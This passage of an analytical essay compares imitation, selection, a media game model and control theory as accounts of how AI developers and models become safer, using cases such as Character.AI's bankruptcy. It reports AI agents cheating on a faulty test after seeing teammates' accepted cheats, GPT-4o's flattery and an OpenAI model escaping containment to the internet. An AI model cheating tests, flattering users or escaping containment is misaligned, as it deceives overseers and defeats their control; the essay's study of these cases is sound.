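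Warnings from honest agents worked better than labels if they came early. In one experiment, a message in the team's chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the cheat was already recorded as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. If companies are similar, criticism of a risky product will influence rivals most before the product has visibly succeeded. Some agents also cheated after seeing honest work fail. When six teammates' correct code had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, although none of them had seen anyone do it.

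Imitation explains changes that happen without a prior penalty. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations copy each other most when they are unsure what works. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a policy linking a model's dangerous abilities to required safeguards, though no fine had prompted them to. Anthropic published first, in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

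But companies often fail to copy improvements they can see. Amazon and Clarifai could have checked their own face-analysis software after the 2018 audit embarrassed Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, yet later audits found large gaps in both companies' programs. This is what the simple update rule predicts for developers that have not been penalised themselves. Imitation also doesn't explain where the first accepted cheat or the first safety framework comes from.

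One could tell imitation from foresight by looking at which safeguards onlookers copy. A developer with foresight adopts a rival's safeguard only if it faces the same danger, while an imitator may adopt one that makes no sense for its own product.

### Selection

An industry can become safer even if no company learns anything. Suppose it has 50 careful companies and 50 careless ones, and penalties drive 20% of the careless companies and 5% of the careful ones out of business each year. After five years, about 39 careful and 16 careless companies remain, so the careful share has risen from 50% to 70%. If carelessness attracts investors and the failure rates are reversed, the careful share falls to 30%.

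Selection accounts for much of the change in some industries. In a 2006 study of American shops, the economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the growth in retail productivity during the 1990s came from more productive shops opening and less productive ones closing, rather than from improvement in the shops that stayed open.

The most prominent AI company to fail after a scandal is Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company settled five cases early in 2026. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

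Character.AI's failure only partly fits selection. The penalties removed a company that had harmed its users, but the company had learned to be more careful before it failed in the market. After the lawsuits it added messages pointing users to mental health services, and in late 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

The lawsuits were probably not the main reason for the bankruptcy either. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Character.AI partly blamed its legal costs but considered the business unsustainable even without them. According to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff in the first eight months of 2026, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue never exceeded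 $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost more than $4 million a month even without legal costs.

The product may also outlast the company that made it. An entity called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the brand, the apps and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the bidder. The new owner would receive adult users' chats but not under-18s' accounts. The sale still needs court approval, and 42 state attorneys general had tried to block an earlier version.

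The buyer has promised to keep Character.AI's safety standards, but many of the employees who learned from the lawsuits have quit, and the chief executive hired in 2025 to improve the company's reputation for safety now works at Disney. Unlike an organism's traits, which die with it, a bankrupt company's product can pass to a new owner that never experienced the penalties.

Selection is weakest among the developers of the most capable models, where the stakes are highest. There are only a few of these companies, and Google and Meta can cover very large fines from their advertising income. Because the companies are few and rarely fail, selection would take many years to improve the industry.

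### A game between developers, users and the press

In May 2024 a new Google search feature recommended putting glue in pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The answer spread on social media, newspapers reported it, and Google adjusted the feature. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses this episode to introduce a mathematical model in which publicity is the only check on developers. Their earlier work on the "commentariat" also included regulators.

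In the game, a developer offers either a safe or an unsafe product, and a user decides whether to adopt it. The developer gains b = 0.4 from every adoption, and making the product safe costs the developer c = 0.1. The user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. Some users always adopt, and others never do. A third group follows a careless news outlet that is right half the time. The rest pay 0.1 to follow a careful outlet that identifies safe and unsafe products correctly with probability q = 0.9.

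| User's habit | User's gain, safe product | User's gain, unsafe product | Developer's gain, safe product | Developer's gain, unsafe product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Adopt everything | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Follow the careless outlet | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Follow the careful outlet | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

A safe developer does better only with users of the careful outlet. With everyone else, safety is just a cost.

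The replicator equation describes how behaviour in such a population changes. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the average, and it spreads faster the larger its advantage. If y is the share of developers that are safe, the textbook form is

rate of change of y = y × (gain of safe developers − average gain of all developers)

With only two kinds of developer, this is the same as

rate of change of y = y × (1 − y) × (gain of safe developers − gain of unsafe developers)

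Let g be the share of users who follow the careful outlet. The outlet sends them to a safe product with probability q and to an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, so safety wins a developer an extra 2q − 1 of these customers. The difference in gains is therefore

(2q − 1) × b × g − c

and safe development spreads only if g is greater than c / ((2q − 1) × b). With the numbers above this is 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.4), or about 31% of users. If the outlet is right only 70% of the time, it takes 63% of users. At an accuracy of 62.5% or below, safety doesn't pay even if every user follows the outlet.

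Raising the cost of safety has a similar effect. By this formula, developers could never gain from safety at a cost above 0.32, even if every user followed an outlet that is right 90% of the time. In the simulations, safe development collapsed at a cost of about 0.25, because there were always some users who did not follow such an outlet. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues put the corresponding limit for the price of careful news at about 0.35. This is hard to reconcile with the payoffs, because once careful news costs more than about 0.21, a user always does better by adopting everything or adopting nothing than by following it. The paper's equations contain a factor that the textbook version lacks, which may explain the difference.

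Careful news is worth its price to users only while between about 41% and 82% of developers are safe. Users do best to adopt nothing when fewer developers are safe, and to trust every developer without buying the news when more are. Unsafe developers then profit from the trusting users until careful news becomes worthwhile again, so the population can cycle. But 38.6% of about 1.2 million starting points ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything.

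The simple update rule misses these cycles because it treats the source of the reward as fixed. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of AI training in general. Standard methods assume that the world stays the same when a system enters it, but people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to what the system does. Public attention to AI incidents may likewise fade because developers have become safer, and this loss of attention may then make them less safe.

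The game's mathematics comes from the study of evolution, but no developer in the game goes bankrupt. In the paper's second set of simulations, each player compares its earnings with those of a random peer and tends to copy the peer if it earned more. Players also occasionally try something random, which allowed populations to escape from the state in which everyone was unsafe. The game therefore describes imitation at least as well as selection, as does He's simulation of firms that copy profitable rivals.

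Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997) that the replicator equation, which models selection, also describes the choices of one simple kind of reinforcement learner when it learns in small steps. An industry's overall record of safe and unsafe releases may therefore look the same whether companies learned, copied each other or went out of business. To find out which happened, researchers have to follow individual companies over time and check whether each one changed its behavior.

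The game covers only harm to the person who uses the product. If an AI system harms other people, its users have no selfish reason to pay for careful news about it. The news outlets in the model make random mistakes but have no bias, and each user listens to only one.

### Control

Engineers often treat safety as keeping a system within limits. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed this view in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). As Popchanovska and colleagues summarise it, legislators and regulators set limits for organisations, managers set limits for operations, and operators set limits for the machine. Instructions pass down through these levels and information passes back up. Accidents happen when a limit is missing or nobody enforces it, or when the information coming back is absent, wrong or late.

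In this account, somebody decides in advance what must not happen, such as two aircraft coming within a certain distance of each other. The people in charge then compare the actual state with the limit and correct the difference. They don't need a penalty to know that a near miss is bad. It counts as a failure of control, whereas the simple update rule treats it as a success because nobody was hurt.

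A late penalty has less influence in reinforcement learning, but in a control system late information can make an otherwise correct response harmful. Suppose a regulator wants to hold some risk at 50 units, finds it at 60, and corrects half of the gap every month. With current figures, the risk falls to 55, then 52.5, and settles near 50. With figures that are three months old, the regulator keeps tightening after the risk has reached 50, because its figures still show 60. The risk drops to 37.5, the regulator then loosens too much, and the risk climbs to 65, higher than where it started, with the swings growing from there.

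The strike on the school in Minab fits this account closely. The US military already had rules against attacking schools, so it didn't need to learn that such attacks were wrong. An investigator using Leveson's approach would look for the missing connection between the analyst's note and the main targeting database, whereas a penalty would leave the military to work out which of many decisions had caused the deaths. OpenAI responded similarly when its model reached the internet. The company had meant to contain the model, found that it had failed to, and strengthened the barrier.

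A company's denial delays information, as Popchanovska and colleagues noted, so it can prolong the harm even if the company later pays in full.

Leveson's theory is weak in that it treats the limits as given. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a control system of this kind, which lists dangers in advance and attaches safeguards to them, but it did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The company had to notice a danger that its limits did not cover. The theory also explains what a well-run system needs better than it explains why people keep one from working. For example, managers hide injuries because their companies punish them for high injury counts, an explanation that comes from the study of rewards.

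A developer's internal records could show whether it works by control or by reward. If it works by control, its response should grow with the distance between a measurement and the limit, whether or not anyone outside knows, whereas if it works by reward, its response should grow with the public outcry. A good test would compare its responses to two similar faults, only one of which reached the newspapers.

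### Matching the accounts to the cases

The table gives the account that fits each case best on present evidence, and a finding that would count against it.

| Learner | Situation | Best-fitting account | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training on users' ratings, as with GPT-4o's flattery | Reinforcement learning, literally | The same flattery in a model trained without those ratings |
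| Model with fixed parameters | Agents that can read their teammates' work | Imitation | Equal cheating whether or not a cheat is visible |
| Developer | Public audits that repeat the same test, as with face analysis | Reinforcement learning | Equal improvement at rivals that nobody had criticised |
| Developer | A large danger that has not yet caused harm, as with Mythos | Foresight | Records showing that the company restricted the model for unrelated reasons |
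| Developer | Uncertainty about good practice, as with the first safety frameworks | Imitation | Companies reaching the same rules without knowing of each other's |
| Developer | A breach of a limit it had already set, as when OpenAI's model reached the internet | Control | No repair after similar breaches that stayed secret |
| Government | Spending on disasters before elections | Reinforcement learning | Equal spending on prevention where voters ignore it |
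| Government | Outdated information in a system with clear rules, as in Minab | Control | Commanders who knew the site was a school and struck it anyway |
| No single learner, only the mix of companies | Many small companies with little money | Selection, though Character.AI is a doubtful example | Improvement mainly within the companies that survive |
| Developers and users together | Public attention that rises and falls with safety | The media game, which combines imitation and selection | Steady attention however safe the products become |
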